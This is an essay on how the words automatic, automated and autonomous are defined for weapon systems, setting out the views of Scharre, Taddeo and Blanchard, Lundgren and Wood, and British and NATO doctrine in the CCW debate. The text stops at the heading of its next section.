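# Automatic, automated and autonomous systems: how the line is drawn and which weapons count as autonomous

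## The three words and the machines they describe

Automatic, automated and autonomous describe machines that work with little or no human involvement. Engineers often rank the terms by increasing sophistication. A toaster is automatic, a lift with its control program is automated, and a robot that finds its own way through an unfamiliar building is, by some accounts, autonomous. There is no agreed boundary between the three, so people who agree on exactly how a machine works may still disagree about which word fits it.

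The disagreement began to matter in practice in May 2014, when states met for the first multilateral talks on autonomous weapons under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts weapons with excessively injurious or indiscriminate effects. Paul Scharre, who had helped shape the Pentagon's policy on such weapons, found strong confusion among the participants about what they were discussing. His paper *Autonomy, “Killer Robots,” and Human Control in the Use of Force* (2014) notes that "autonomous robot" can bring to mind a Roomba vacuum cleaner or the Terminator. The states later turned their informal meetings into a Group of Governmental Experts. The definition of "autonomous" will determine whether any rule they adopt applies only to future machines or also to guns and missiles that navies and armies have used for decades.

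### Five machines

Every machine in the dispute senses, decides and acts, to use the terms in Boulanin and Verbruggen's *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2017), a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute. Sensors collect data, which software interprets in the more elaborate machines. A control system uses the result to choose an action, and motors, switches or warheads carry it out. Both very simple and very complicated devices follow these three steps, and five examples show how much the steps can vary.

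A mechanical thermostat senses only the temperature of a room and stores one setting, which somebody chose by turning a dial. A switch turns the heating on when the room is colder than the setting and off when the room is warm enough. The thermostat keeps no record of past temperatures and has no model of the house, so an open window affects it only by cooling the air around it.

A pressure-activated landmine senses weight. Boulanin and Verbruggen describe its whole control system as a single if-then rule, under which the mine detonates if the load on it is between X and Y kilogrammes. Once it is laid, it operates without human involvement, and it responds the same way to a farmer as to a soldier of the same weight. It works much like the thermostat, with a threshold and a fixed response, though the mine acts only once.

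Warships carry close-in guns to shoot down missiles that get past their other defences. The best known is the American Phalanx, a rapid-fire gun with its own radar and computer. The radar detects approaching objects, and the computer works out where each one is and where it is heading. If an object matches the stored parameters for a threat, the computer aims the gun at it. If the crew has switched on automatic mode, the gun fires within seconds of detecting a target, according to *Future Unmanned System Technologies* (Haider and Catarrasi, 2016), a study from the Joint Air Power Competence Centre, a military research centre in Germany that works on NATO questions. The study reports a common understanding within NATO that lethal weapons should not have autonomous capabilities, and it names Phalanx among the systems that have almost reached that limit.

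The Israeli Harpy is a loitering munition, a weapon that flies over an area until it finds something to attack. It detects radar emissions and stores the criteria that identify a radar as an enemy's. These criteria form its target profile, the sensor pattern that a weapon treats as a target. The crew launches the Harpy on a one-way flight towards a region where they believe there are enemy radars. It searches a wide area, and when it detects an emission that fits the profile, it dives into the source and destroys it. The crew does not know which radar it will hit, only that the radar will match the profile.

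Scharre writes that the Harpy's design may not differ radically from that of an ordinary anti-radar missile, which a pilot fires at a particular radar. Their seekers may work the same way, though the Harpy stays in the air longer and most likely has a wider field of view. The larger difference is that the pilot intends to hit a known radar, while the Harpy's operator intends to hit any radar in the region. This is a difficulty for anyone who wants to judge a weapon's autonomy from its design alone.

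The fifth machine, more a type of weapon than a particular product, is a munition whose target-recognition software engineers have trained on data. Much target-detection software searches raw sensor data for predefined patterns and compares them with examples in its memory. Programmers who write such software by hand define both the problem and the way to solve it. With machine learning, they instead supply many real-world examples, and a training procedure extracts statistical relationships from them. The munition carries the learned numerical values. In flight, its camera or infrared sensor produces an image, and the software uses those values to compute how well the image fits a class such as "tank". If the fit is close enough, the munition steers toward the object. If the values no longer change after training, engineers call the model frozen.

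In 2017, Boulanin and Verbruggen described machine learning in weapons as still experimental. They also reported that image-recognition software makes errors no person would make. In one study, a program that had correctly labelled an image of a lion labelled it a library after a change too slight for the human eye to see. The trained munition and the Harpy nonetheless go through the same steps of search, match and attack, though their target profiles come from different sources.

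### What the words mean

"Automatic" is the easiest of the three words to define. In the usual technical sense, given by Boulanin and Verbruggen, an automatic system responds mechanically to sensory input, follows predefined procedures and cannot handle uncertainty in its surroundings. Their example is a factory robot arm. Scharre lists trip wires, mines, toasters and old thermostats.

An automated system follows a longer set of written rules, and somebody who knows the rules can predict its output. Haider and Catarrasi illustrate this with a lift. When a passenger presses a button, the controller lights the button, closes the door, waits for the signal that the door has closed and starts the motor. When the cabin reaches the floor, the controller stops the motor, switches off the light and opens the door. An aircraft's autopilot manages many more sensors and sub-systems but works on the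 same principle. It compares a sensed state with a desired one and triggers a predefined action when they differ. Haider and Catarrasi derive three marks of automation from these examples: people have fixed the sequence beforehand, the number of possible actions is finite, and the behaviour is therefore predictable.

"Autonomous" has a wide and a narrow sense in engineering. In the wide sense, a machine is autonomous if it performs a task without further human input once someone has activated it. In the narrow sense, only machines that direct or teach themselves, or whose behaviour can't be predicted directly from their code, are autonomous. Scharre illustrates all three words with thermostats, which do the same job of keeping a house warm. The old mechanical thermostat is automatic, a modern programmable one is automated, and the Nest "learning thermostat" is autonomous.

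The wide and narrow uses of "autonomous" classify the simplest machines differently. Haider and Catarrasi quote the Oxford dictionary's definition of "automatic" as "working by itself with little or no direct human control", which is very nearly what "autonomous" means in the wide use. A mechanical thermostat is then both automatic and autonomous, and the second word adds nothing to the first, whereas in the narrow use the thermostat is not autonomous. Scharre concedes in his later essay for War on the Rocks, *Between a Roomba and a Terminator* (2015), that there are no clear boundaries between the degrees of complexity, and his own wording varies. He gives self-driving cars as an example of automated machines, but a little later, when discussing what the car does without its passenger, he calls it an "autonomous car".

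Philosophers use "autonomous" in an older sense. The Greek *autonomos* joins the words for self and law, and describes someone who makes their own law rather than taking it from somebody else. Autonomy was central to morality for Immanuel Kant, whom Haider and Catarrasi cite. He held that a rational being binds itself by a law that it wills for everyone. Moral autonomy in this sense means governing oneself by reasons one can answer for. None of the five machines is close to having it. Somebody else turned the thermostat's dial and chose the mine's load limits, and even the trained munition serves a purpose that its makers set.

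Engineers kept the sense of "autonomous" that means free from outside direction, as in an autonomous region with its own government, and dropped the idea of making a law for oneself. An engineer who says a missile homes autonomously means only that nobody is steering it, and does not imply that it makes choices or bears responsibility. Some writers nevertheless want to reserve the word for beings with intelligence and free will. Haider and Catarrasi doubt that machines will ever be autonomous in the philosophical sense, and they propose a middle term, "autonomic", for a system that selects its own steps towards a goal people have given it.

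### In, on and out of the loop

Military writers usually describe a person's role in relation to a loop, the repeated cycle in which a system senses, decides and acts. A person is in the loop when the machine performs a function for a while, then stops and waits for human input before continuing. A person is on the loop when the machine carries on by itself while someone monitors it and can intervene. A person is out of the loop when nobody can intervene. These three kinds of system are also called semi-autonomous, supervised autonomous and fully autonomous, respectively.

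Operators can switch a single weapon from one arrangement to another. Scharre's examples are Aegis, an American ship-based defensive system, and Patriot, a land-based missile defence. Both have modes in which a human remains in the loop for each engagement, and wartime modes in which the system engages any incoming threat that fits its parameters while the operators supervise. The wartime modes exist because salvos of rockets or missiles can arrive faster than people can approve the shots one by one. Scharre told the CCW meeting of April 2015 that at least 30 countries had such supervised defences (Center for a New American Security, *Presentation at the United Nations Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons*, 2015). They used them narrowly, to protect fixed installations and vehicles with people aboard, and the operators could disable the system by hand if it did not respond to their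 commands.

This kind of supervision offers less protection than the phrase suggests, because operators may not know that a system is malfunctioning until it has fired on the wrong target. They can then shut it down to prevent further mistakes.

A person can also be in the loop without controlling the weapon until it hits. A pilot may fire an air-to-air missile at an aircraft too far away to see, judging whether to attack from computer-presented radar data, altitude, airspeed and identification signals. Some missiles lock on only after launch. They fly to a point in space, switch on a seeker and home in on whatever fits their parameters, and the pilot cannot recall them or correct their course. Scharre still counts the pilot as in the loop, because a person chose that aircraft, or that group of aircraft, and used tactics to make sure that nothing else would be within the seeker's reach when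 it switched on.

A weapon's place in this scheme can therefore depend on how people use it. The American sensor fuzed weapon scatters submunitions with infrared sensors over a group of vehicles, and each submunition fires at a hot object beneath it. A pilot who has seen a column of tanks and releases the weapon over it has selected the target, even though nobody has assigned each submunition to a particular tank. Scharre argues that if the pilot released it blindly over an area, the weapon would be selecting its own targets.

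### Three dimensions

A person can thus be in the loop for one function and out of it for another, so "human in the loop" is incomplete unless it specifies the function. Scharre argues that people use the word "autonomy" for three separate things: the relationship of command and control between human and machine, the complexity of the machine, and the type of task or decision it performs. "In", "on" and "out of the loop" describe the relationship, while "automatic", "automated" and "autonomous", in their narrow sense, describe the complexity. Neither set of terms describes the task, which has to be stated separately.

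His favourite comparison is between a toaster and a mine. Both work by a simple mechanical switch, and both leave the human out of the loop once activated. They have the same relationship with the human and the same complexity, so only the difference in task explains why diplomats discuss mines and not toasters. The statement that CNAS published calls the task the most important of the three dimensions, and applies the point to cars. A self-driving car stops, goes, changes lanes and perhaps picks the route, but presumably a person still chooses the destination. Calling the car autonomous without saying which function it performs on its own leaves out the most important information.

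The five machines come out as follows.

| Machine | Person's position once it is running | What guides the response | Task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanical thermostat | Out of the loop while the house is empty | One threshold | Switching the heating |
| Landmine | Out of the loop | One if-then rule | Exploding under a load |
| Ship's gun in automatic mode | On the loop | Radar tracking and threat parameters | Selecting and shooting at incoming missiles |
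| Harpy | Out of the loop | A stored profile of radar emissions | Selecting and destroying radars |
| Munition with learned recognition | Depends on how a force uses it | A profile learned from data | Selecting and attacking objects of a trained class |

Haider and Catarrasi do not treat the dimensions as independent. They hold that the more automated a machine is, the less human involvement it typically requires. This is a reasonable description of aircraft over the past century, since designers had to build better autopilots before pilots could let go of the controls. But it fails as a general law, and Scharre has the better argument on this point. The mine is a counterexample, because hardly any weapon is simpler and none needs less attention once it is in place.

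### The ten-level scale and its critics

Attempts to measure autonomy on a single scale are much older than the debate about weapons. The best-known scale comes from Sheridan and Verplank (1978), *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*. It has ten levels, which describe how a computer might share the work with the operator of a teleoperator, a remotely controlled vehicle with sensors and mechanical arms. At level 1 the human does the whole job up to the point of handing it to the computer to implement. In the next few levels the computer works out the options and then recommends one. At level 5 it selects an action and carries it out if the human approves, and at level 6 it leaves the human time to stop the action. From level 7 upwards it does the whole job, and the levels differ in how much it reports afterwards. At level 10 the computer decides whether to do the job at all,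 and whether to tell the human about it.

The scale is finer than the image of the loop because it separates finding the options, choosing among them, approving the choice and reporting the result. A ship's gun that waits for consent is at level 5. In automatic mode it fits awkwardly around level 6, since a supervisor who can stop the gun may have only seconds to do so. The scale doesn't measure a machine's complexity or the kind of task it does, so a thermostat that heats an empty house and reports to nobody would rank near the top.

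Later developers treated the levels as stages that machines pass through as they improve. In 2012 the Defense Science Board, which advises the US Department of Defense, recommended that the department abandon the debate over levels, and Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues defended that recommendation in *The Seven Deadly Myths of “Autonomous Systems”* (2013). A machine on a mission performs many functions, some of them at the same time, and the division of labour with people can differ for each function and change from minute to minute, so no single number describes the whole machine. The levels also treat different kinds of work as interchangeable, such as reasoning and acting, or working alone and working in a team. They do not form a reliable order either, because it is not always clear which of two actions should rank higher.

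Bradshaw and colleagues argue that the trouble with the order has a deeper cause, which is that "autonomy" conflates two properties. Self-sufficiency is a thing's capability to take care of itself, and self-directedness is its freedom from outside control. NASA's early Mars rovers were high in self-sufficiency and low in self-directedness. They had advanced capabilities for acting by themselves, but a failure on Mars would have been very costly and NASA did not fully trust them, so a sizeable team of engineers managed their activity in detail. Bradshaw and colleagues use the term over-trust for the opposite case, in which a machine has more freedom than its abilities warrant. A one-dimensional scale represents neither case well, because it ranks a machine by either what it can do or what it is allowed to do, and leaves out the other.

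This criticism may apply more to how people use Sheridan and Verplank's taxonomy than to the taxonomy itself. In the passage that Bradshaw and colleagues quote, the Defense Science Board complains that people often misinterpret the taxonomy by assuming that a vehicle operates at one level throughout. The ten levels still describe well enough who does what in a single decision at a given moment, but the criticism does rule out using them to rank whole machines.

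Bradshaw and colleagues argue that nothing is autonomous without qualification. A Navy SEAL depends on his team, and no machine performs competently in every situation. But even the simplest machine can seem autonomous if its task is narrow enough. They describe the thermostat as admirably self-sufficient and self-directed at its limited job, but note that a typical home model would not work as an outdoor sensor in Antarctica.

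The thermostat does its task without supervision, yet most engineers still call it automatic. Perhaps it lacks something inside, such as a richer set of internal states or the ability to revise its own rules. Perhaps it is just too easy to understand, and a user who could not follow its workings would call the same device autonomous. Or perhaps the word should depend on whether the machine has taken over a task from a person, however simple its mechanism. Each of these possibilities is the basis of a competing view of what would have to change for an automatic machine to become autonomous.

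## The view that autonomy is a property of the machine

A guided missile and a thermostat both work without supervision, so anyone who calls only the missile autonomous must identify another difference between them. One view is that this difference lies inside the machine and doesn't depend on whether anyone is watching it or understands how it works. Supporters of this view disagree about what makes a machine autonomous. Some require an internal state that the machine can change by itself. British military doctrine from 2011 required the machine to understand what a commander wants. The strictest writers require moral judgement and conclude that no autonomous machine exists.

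### A state that changes by itself

Taddeo and Blanchard (2022), in *A Comparative Analysis of the Definitions of Autonomous Weapons Systems*, compared twelve definitions from states and international organisations and then proposed their own. They disagree with a 2018 British concept note that called the assessment of autonomy "subjective and contextual". They accept that the border between automation and autonomy is blurred, but they hold that research on artificial agents has a fairly clear account of the difference, and that the difference does not depend on who makes the assessment.

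On this account, an automatic machine pursues no goal. Its actions are fixed in advance and change only when a pre-selected trigger or a person acts on it. An autonomous weapon must at least be able to change its own internal states to reach a given goal in changing surroundings, without another agent's direct intervention. It may also have some ability to change its transition rules, which take it from one internal state to the next. It counts as a weapon because somebody deploys it to exert kinetic force on an object or a person, and because it can identify, select or attack the target without another agent's intervention.

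These conditions do not include human control. Taddeo and Blanchard treat a person's position in, on or out of the loop as a way of using the weapon, and they criticise France and others for conflating autonomy with the absence of control. People can still supervise and switch off a machine that needs no intervention. Separating autonomy from control lets a government ask how much control people should keep over a weapon without first settling what kind of machine it is.

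A simple model shows what the conditions amount to. Suppose that a machine works in steps. At each step it holds an internal state, receives an input from its sensors, and computes two things:

next state = *f*(state, input), and action = *g*(state, input)

Here *f* is the transition rule, and *g* determines what the machine does. In the simplest automatic machine, the stored values never change, so *f*(state, input) = state, and the machine's action depends only on its current input. A machine whose state changes may respond differently to the same input on two occasions, so predicting its response requires knowing its history as well as its current input. An engineer can check for this by giving the machine the same input at different times. The result does not depend on who runs the test or how well they understand the mechanism, which is the best reason for thinking that the two machines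 really differ in kind.

The minimum condition applies to both formulas. In some situations, *f* must produce a state that differs from the present one without another agent making the change. The new state must also affect the result of *g*. Taddeo and Blanchard equate a transition between states with a change in behaviour, so a counter that no other part of the machine reads would not be enough. The change must also serve a goal.

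Taddeo and Blanchard draw on an account by Floridi and Sanders (2004), for whom an agent is autonomous if it can change state "without direct response to interaction". In the model, this means that *f* sometimes changes the state when there is no input. This is not equivalent to changing state without another agent's intervention, although Taddeo and Blanchard use the two wordings as if they were equivalent. If a fall in temperature changes a machine's state, no other agent has intervened, but the change is still a direct response to something outside the machine.

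To have the optional ability, a machine must also be able to replace its transition rule *f* based on experience. This part of the definition depends more on the observer than the rest does. A machine that changes its rule can always be redescribed as one with a larger state, which combines the old state and the old rule, and a fixed procedure for updating both. Which description fits depends on the level of abstraction, the set of features the observer considers. Taddeo and Blanchard give the weights of a neural network as an example of an internal state, so a network that keeps adjusting its weights is changing its state and may never change its transition rule.

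### A thermostat, a mine and a timer

The mechanical thermostat with a single dial fails the minimum condition because only a person can change the setting it stores. But many thermostats have two thresholds, so the heating does not switch on and off every few seconds. Suppose the heating comes on below 18 degrees and goes off above 20. At 19 degrees it stays on if it was already on and off if it was already off, so the thermostat's action depends on its state as well as on the temperature. That state changes without any agent changing it, and the changes serve the goal of keeping the room warm. This thermostat is therefore an autonomous machine under Taddeo and Blanchard's wording, though not a weapon, but it is not autonomous under Floridi and Sanders's wording, because each change is a direct response to the temperature.

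Taddeo and Blanchard classify the landmine as an automatic machine. In their model it has two states, armed and exploded, and it changes from armed to exploded only when the load on it is within set limits. The load usually comes from another agent, the victim.

Some mines carry a timer that makes them inert after a set period, so that they do not go on endangering people after the fighting. The internal state of such a mine has to include the time remaining. When nothing is pressing on it,

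*f*(armed with *n* days left, no load) = armed with *n* − 1 days left

and when *n* reaches zero the mine becomes inert. The same footstep that would have set it off on one day has no effect on the next. The state changes unprompted and the change alters the mine's behaviour, so the mine is autonomous by Floridi and Sanders's test.

The mine also seems to meet every part of Taddeo and Blanchard's definition. It changes its own state without anyone intervening. Its makers gave it the goals of stopping enemy soldiers for a month and then ceasing to be a danger. People deploy it to exert force. It cannot identify or select a target the way a radar operator does, but it can attack one, and the definition requires only that a weapon be able to "identify, select or attack" its target.

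They could try to exclude it by requiring that the change of state serve the attack, which becoming inert does not. But some mines have a timer that arms them an hour after the soldier who laid them has left. Arming does serve the attack, so, oddly, a mine with an arming timer would be autonomous and a mine with a disarming timer would not, even though the two timers may be identical.

A better fix is to require feedback. Taddeo and Blanchard mention elsewhere that autonomous weapons adjust their actions according to feedback from the environment, whereas a timer responds only to the passing of time. If a machine's changes of state must depend on how close it is to its goal, neither kind of timer counts as autonomous, but the thermostat with two thresholds does. To exclude that thermostat as well as the timers, the definition would have to require both that the machine's state sometimes changes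 unprompted and that feedback corrects it.

| Machine | What it stores | State changes without input | Feedback guides the changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat with one setting | The setting | No | No |
| Thermostat with two thresholds | Whether the heating is on | No | Yes |
| Landmine | Whether it is armed | No | No |
| Landmine with a timer | Whether it is armed, and the time left | Yes | No |
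| Programmable thermostat | The hour, the setting and whether the heating is on | Yes | Yes |
| Ship's gun in automatic mode | Where each approaching object is and where it is heading | Yes | Yes |

The ship's gun meets the double requirement if its computer tracks targets in the usual way, moving each estimated position forward between radar readings and correcting it when the next reading arrives. A programmable thermostat, which lowers its own setting at night, also meets the requirement, though Scharre classed it as automated. The requirement does distinguish between machines, but it counts simpler ones as autonomous than most people who use the word would expect.

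Britain's aviation regulator, the CAA, takes a simpler approach. Its guidance for people who fly drones, *GM1 Article 2(17) Definitions*, does not count a pre-programmed emergency procedure as autonomous operation, for example when a drone returns home automatically after losing its control link. The same reasoning would exclude the mine's timer, but Taddeo and Blanchard cannot adopt it, since they hold that rule-based systems, as well as learning ones, can be autonomous. Their example of a weapon that cannot adapt has a sensor that detects an incoming object and an algorithm that then triggers a shot to destroy it. This brief description distinguishes the weapon from a mine only by its sensor. A real ship's gun also differs in the computation it performs between detection and firing, and the definition would be better if it described that computation in more detail.

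### Weapons with a will of their own

In *Defining semi-autonomous, automated and autonomous weapon systems*, Caron (2020) draws the line much higher. He calls a weapon semi-autonomous if it can do some things itself, such as fly to a location, but a person has to fire, as with the American Reaper drone. Automated weapons are programmed to fire at specific targets without a person's direct intervention. His main examples are the SGR-A1, a South Korean gun that can identify and fire at enemy combatants, and Iron Dome, the Israeli defence against rockets. When Iron Dome's radar detects a rocket, an algorithm determines within seconds what type it is and whether it is heading for a populated area or a military site. The system launches an interceptor only if the rocket is heading for one of these.

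Iron Dome is autonomous by Taddeo and Blanchard's definition, because it updates an internal state in pursuit of a goal. For Caron it is automated, because its response comes from an algorithm that people wrote. He argues that an autonomous act is deliberate and results from the agent's own will. Neither breathing nor acting under hypnosis is autonomous in this sense. The agent must also deliberate about right and wrong. An autonomous weapon would therefore have to exercise moral judgement about whom to kill, and no such weapon exists.

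His typology uses two different criteria. He distinguishes semi-autonomous from automated weapons by whether a person fires, which concerns the relationship between human and machine, and automated from autonomous weapons by whether the machine has a will, which concerns the machine alone. A weapon could in principle have a will and still wait for permission to fire, and such a weapon would not clearly fit any of his categories.

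Caron also finds it hard to keep to his strict sense. Later in the same article he calls the landmine an unintelligent autonomous weapon. He also applies the word "autonomous" to a German torpedo of the Second World War that steered towards the sound of ships, and to Iron Dome itself, which he ranks among the "more clever autonomous systems". These weapons are autonomous only in the wide sense, which he returns to as soon as he needs to compare real weapons.

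### The British requirement of understanding

Companies and researchers were using "automatic" and "autonomous" interchangeably, sometimes for the same aircraft, when the UK Ministry of Defence published *JDN 2/11* (2011), a doctrine note on unmanned aircraft. The note acknowledged that no definitions would suit every community and offered two simple ones for military use. It used "automated" in the usual sense, for a system that follows rules and behaves predictably. It defined an autonomous system as one "capable of understanding higher level intent and direction". Such a system uses this understanding and its perception of its surroundings to choose among several courses of action and bring about a desired state. It does not depend on human oversight, though people may still oversee it. Its overall activity will be predictable, but its individual actions may not be.

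There is a good argument for drawing the line here, because carrying out an instruction is different from serving its purpose. Suppose that a commander orders the destruction of a bridge to stop an enemy column, and the column surrenders before reaching it. A subordinate who understood the order would leave the bridge standing. A machine that had only the instruction would destroy it, however skilfully it had navigated there. The UK made much the same point to the CCW meetings in 2016, in a statement that Taddeo and Blanchard reproduce. It said that a fully autonomous weapon would understand what a commander intended and, perhaps more importantly, why, and could abort an attack for that reason. More internal states would not be enough to give a machine this ability, since it could have millions of them without any that represented what the attack was for.

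The note set a very high standard for autonomy. Autonomous systems would "in effect, be self-aware", understand situations as well as a human being, and respond at least as well as a crewed aircraft. The ministry acknowledged that nobody could yet build such a system and that no aircraft in service or in development qualified. It also foresaw that people would describe future systems with very complex control rules as autonomous. It instructed its staff to keep calling these systems automated as long as they followed rules and lacked human levels of understanding.

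The test has two parts, one about rules and one about understanding. The part about rules does little to distinguish autonomous systems from others, because all software follows rules in some sense. The distinction therefore depends on understanding, which the note explains only by comparison with a human crew, whose responses an autonomous system would match or surpass. This comparison tests behaviour, and a good enough rule-following machine might pass it without understanding anything. The definition therefore relies on the machine's outward behaviour, although it was meant to describe what happens inside the machine.

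In 2017 the UK Ministry of Defence repeated both definitions in a fuller doctrine publication and explained that British policy on autonomous weapons and the British reading of international law depended on them. The ministry also said that the UK had no fully autonomous weapons and did not intend to develop them, and that such weapons did not exist and might never exist.

Critics objected that Britain set a high standard for calling a weapon autonomous while promising not to develop any that met it. *The new UK joint doctrine note, definitions of autonomy, and human control*, by Article 36, a group that campaigns on weapons law, called the definition far-fetched. It argued that the promise left the government free to develop weapons whose computers would repeatedly choose targets. Taddeo and Blanchard, whose research the ministry funded, agree. They add that weapons below the British threshold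 are either hard to classify or treated as merely automatic, so nobody examines the problems they raise. The commentary *So Just What Is a Killer Robot* also found the British definition less realistic than the American one of 2012, which covers weapons that can select and engage targets without further human intervention.

In 2018 the House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence took up the complaint. According to Taddeo and Blanchard, the committee considered the UK "out of step" with its partners because they defined these weapons by whether a person intervened, while the UK defined them by what the system could understand. The committee recommended that the UK bring its definition into line with theirs. When Lord Browne asked about this in April 2019, the government answered that the CCW expert group had not yet reached consensus on a definition.

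France attracted the same criticism. Its 2016 definition covered only weapons with no link to the military chain of command, and France said that such weapons did not yet exist. A later article in War on the Rocks asked whether France was defining autonomous weapons as "something nobody ever wanted", and so making more realistic systems look acceptable.

### The British position since 2022

The UK Ministry of Defence has withdrawn its 2017 publication, *Unmanned Aircraft Systems (JDP 0-30.2)*, and replaced it with *UK Air Power* (2022). According to Lundgren and Wood's *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), the new text softens the strict definition, though it does not go as far as the American one. The new text repeats the assurance for aircraft, stating that the UK has no "armed autonomous aircraft systems" and does not intend to develop them. Because the definition is now less strict,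 the assurance presumably excludes somewhat more than it used to.

The current British meaning is harder to establish because, as Taddeo and Blanchard note, by 2022 the UK had adopted NATO's definition without abandoning its own earlier ones. NATO defines an autonomous system as one that decides and acts to accomplish desired goals within defined parameters, following an optimal but potentially unpredictable course. This definition drops the requirement that a system understand intent, but leaves unclear whether the goals are a general's strategic aims or the immediate objective of one machine.

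Under the UK Ministry of Defence's *UK Terminology Supplement to NATOTerm* (2023), staff should take definitions of all military terms first from the *Concise Oxford English Dictionary*, where it has one that fits the context, then from NATO's terminology database, and only then from the British supplement. In the same year, a House of Lords committee pointed out that the UK had no operational definition of autonomous weapons, according to *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025), a conference paper with the same title as Lundgren and Wood's. The UK thus seems to have abandoned its demanding definition without adopting another national definition to replace it.

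### Moral autonomy

Even a machine that understood its orders perfectly would lack autonomy in Kant's sense, because it would still be following orders. Alwardt and Krüger (2016), in *Autonomy of Weapon Systems*, stress that others can hold an individual morally accountable because of this kind of autonomy, and they do not think the idea fits machines. Robots are not individuals, they do not develop self-determination as they age, and it is hard to believe that anyone will soon hold one accountable for its actions.

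Machine autonomy means only acting without someone directing each act. In 2013 the political theorist Heather Roff, quoted by Lundgren and Wood, called it fundamentally different from moral autonomy. Others go further and deny that machines decide anything. Israel told the CCW meetings in 2018 that humans always make the decisions and that autonomous weapons are only the subject of those decisions. Lundgren and Wood say that people make choices while machines only execute processes, so every machine is in this sense automatic. France's Defence Ethics Committee stresses in its *Opinion on the integration of autonomy into lethal weapon systems* that a so-called autonomous system does not define its own rules.

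In the earlier model, whatever a machine does follows from *f* and *g*, and people wrote either these or the procedure that produced them. If the machine can change *f*, it does so by a further procedure, which also came from people. Adding more layers doesn't change this, so the machine never acts on a law of its own making. Researchers might one day identify the patterns in human moral decisions and program them into a robot, but Caron would still call the result an advanced form of pre-programming.

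If an origin outside oneself rules out autonomy, as this argument holds, people may not have it either, because nobody chooses their own genes or upbringing. The reply that people can start a chain of events by themselves, as "first movers", assumes a disputed position on free will. Lundgren and Wood concede in a footnote that their contrast assumes that first movers exist.

The argument from accountability does not need that assumption. A court can ask a commander for reasons, judge whether they were good ones, and punish the commander if they were not. It could do nothing comparable with a missile. Roff said in an interview with the Future of Life Institute that "you can't offload your moral obligation to a non-moral agent". The commander has to take precautions and weigh proportionality in each attack, and the weapon cannot do this on the commander's behalf. Reserving "autonomous" for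 moral agents guards against the idea that responsibility has passed to the machine.

But moral autonomy is useless for classifying weapons, because no weapon has it. The landmine, the Harpy and the munition with learned recognition all fall into the same class, and a treaty that banned only morally autonomous weapons would ban nothing. Nor does saying "no machine is autonomous" in this sense refute the engineers who call a missile autonomous, since Roff's distinction shows that the two sides can mean different things by the word.

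Alwardt and Krüger respond to the difficulty by considering factors outside the machine. In one of their two schemes, a system that does a whole task without human input is automatic if it works in a predictable environment and autonomous if it works in an unpredictable one. A robot could therefore change from automatic to autonomous when its owner moved it from a fenced-off factory floor to a street. Their other scheme has three dimensions: human control, the complexity of the environment, and a property of the machine they call system intelligence, which they rate from 1 to 7. They give an anti-personnel mine the lowest rating for intelligence and a Phalanx gun a 4, yet they rate human control over the mine as lower. This is consistent with Scharre's point that a machine's complexity and human control over it are separate. Alwardt and Krüger describe their ratings as rough estimates.

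### The case against demanding definitions

Lundgren and Wood think it is a mistake to search for a demanding definition. They distinguish definitions that try to capture how the world is divided from definitions that people build for a purpose. They argue that man-made objects do not fall into natural kinds as animals do, and that technology keeps changing, so a definition of autonomous weapons should above all be useful. It should also be neutral, meaning that it should not settle later debates in advance, ensure by its wording that the weapons do or do not exist, or tie a whole technology to one use. Their definition therefore places few conditions on a weapon's internal workings and starts from what the weapon does without human input.

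This is the real disagreement with Taddeo and Blanchard, who also want a neutral definition but expect to get one by describing the technology correctly. Each side is partly right. Anyone can test whether a machine's state changes by itself, and general usage does not change the answer. But people do not have to call such a machine "autonomous", and when they choose where to apply the word they have to consider what they need it for.

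The British definition of 2011 easily fails these tests. By definition, no existing weapon counted as autonomous, and Lundgren and Wood suspect that this served a political purpose by letting the government reject autonomous weapons. But their rule about existence is too strict, because a state that wants to ban a weapon before anyone builds it has to define something that does not yet exist. Even Russia, which opposed such a ban on autonomous weapons in 2017, acknowledged precedents for preventive bans. The narrow British definition did harm because the government used it to describe its current arsenal, which made a promise sound more restrictive than it was.

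In its 2018 definition, which Taddeo and Blanchard include in their survey, China far more plainly prejudges whether autonomous weapons could be lawful. To count as a lethal autonomous weapon, a device must, among other things, be impossible to stop once started and kill and maim regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets. The law of war already forbids weapons that nobody can direct at a specific military objective, so any weapon that met this definition would be unlawful.

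Lundgren and Wood nevertheless direct most of their criticism at Taddeo and Blanchard, whose definition they consider the most developed of the demanding ones. Some of their objections are sound. Because the definition mentions only kinetic force against physical things, it leaves out systems that jam a drone's navigation or attack software, although such systems have become central to modern war. It also makes a weapon's status depend on why someone deployed it. An armed drone that can choose its own targets would not be an autonomous weapon during a reconnaissance flight, but would become one if its overseers changed the mission halfway. A self-driving car would become an autonomous weapon if an insurgent used it to ram a gate, though it seems more natural to say that the insurgent is using a car as a weapon.

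Other objections are weaker. One is that "artificial agent" would include human clones. Another is that agency implies responsibility, so no existing machine could be an agent. But Taddeo and Blanchard take the word "agent" from computer science, where it means a system that senses and acts and need not be responsible for anything. A third objection is that a weapon "able to" select targets would stop meeting the definition whenever it broke down. This is fair, but a few extra words in the definition would fix it.

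Lundgren and Wood's most serious objection is that Taddeo and Blanchard's definition makes autonomous weapons illegal from the start. A weapon that keeps learning in the field may not behave as it did when its owner tested it, which complicates the legal review that new weapons must undergo. Lundgren and Wood argue that if a definition requires such learning, a total ban is the only reasonable conclusion. They say Taddeo and Blanchard's definition goes even further, because it requires a weapon to be able to change its internal states and potentially its programming.

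The wording does not support this, because the definition says that an autonomous weapon "may also be endowed with" some ability to change its transition rules. Taddeo and Blanchard treat this ability as optional, since they say that such weapons can function without adapting and count rule-based systems as autonomous. The only required part is the change of internal state, which does not prevent testing. The tracking computer of a ship's gun changes its state with every radar reading while its rules stay the same, and navies have used such guns for decades. Almost all guided missiles change state too, and they would be unlawful if that were enough to make a weapon unlawful.

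Lundgren and Wood's reading of the definition has some basis. When Taddeo and Blanchard explain it, they write at one point as if the ability to change rules were part of what makes a weapon autonomous, and they criticise other definitions for leaving out adaptation. Lundgren and Wood add that the pair's later papers against autonomous weapons rely on this definition but assume that the weapons learn continuously. Such an argument would apply only to weapons with this optional ability, not to everything the definition covers. The charge of prejudging the law therefore holds against definitions that require learning, such as China's, which required a device to learn by itself and exceed human expectations. The charge fails against the requirement of a changing internal state, which the mine with a timer suggests is too easy to meet.

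## The view that autonomy depends on what the user understands

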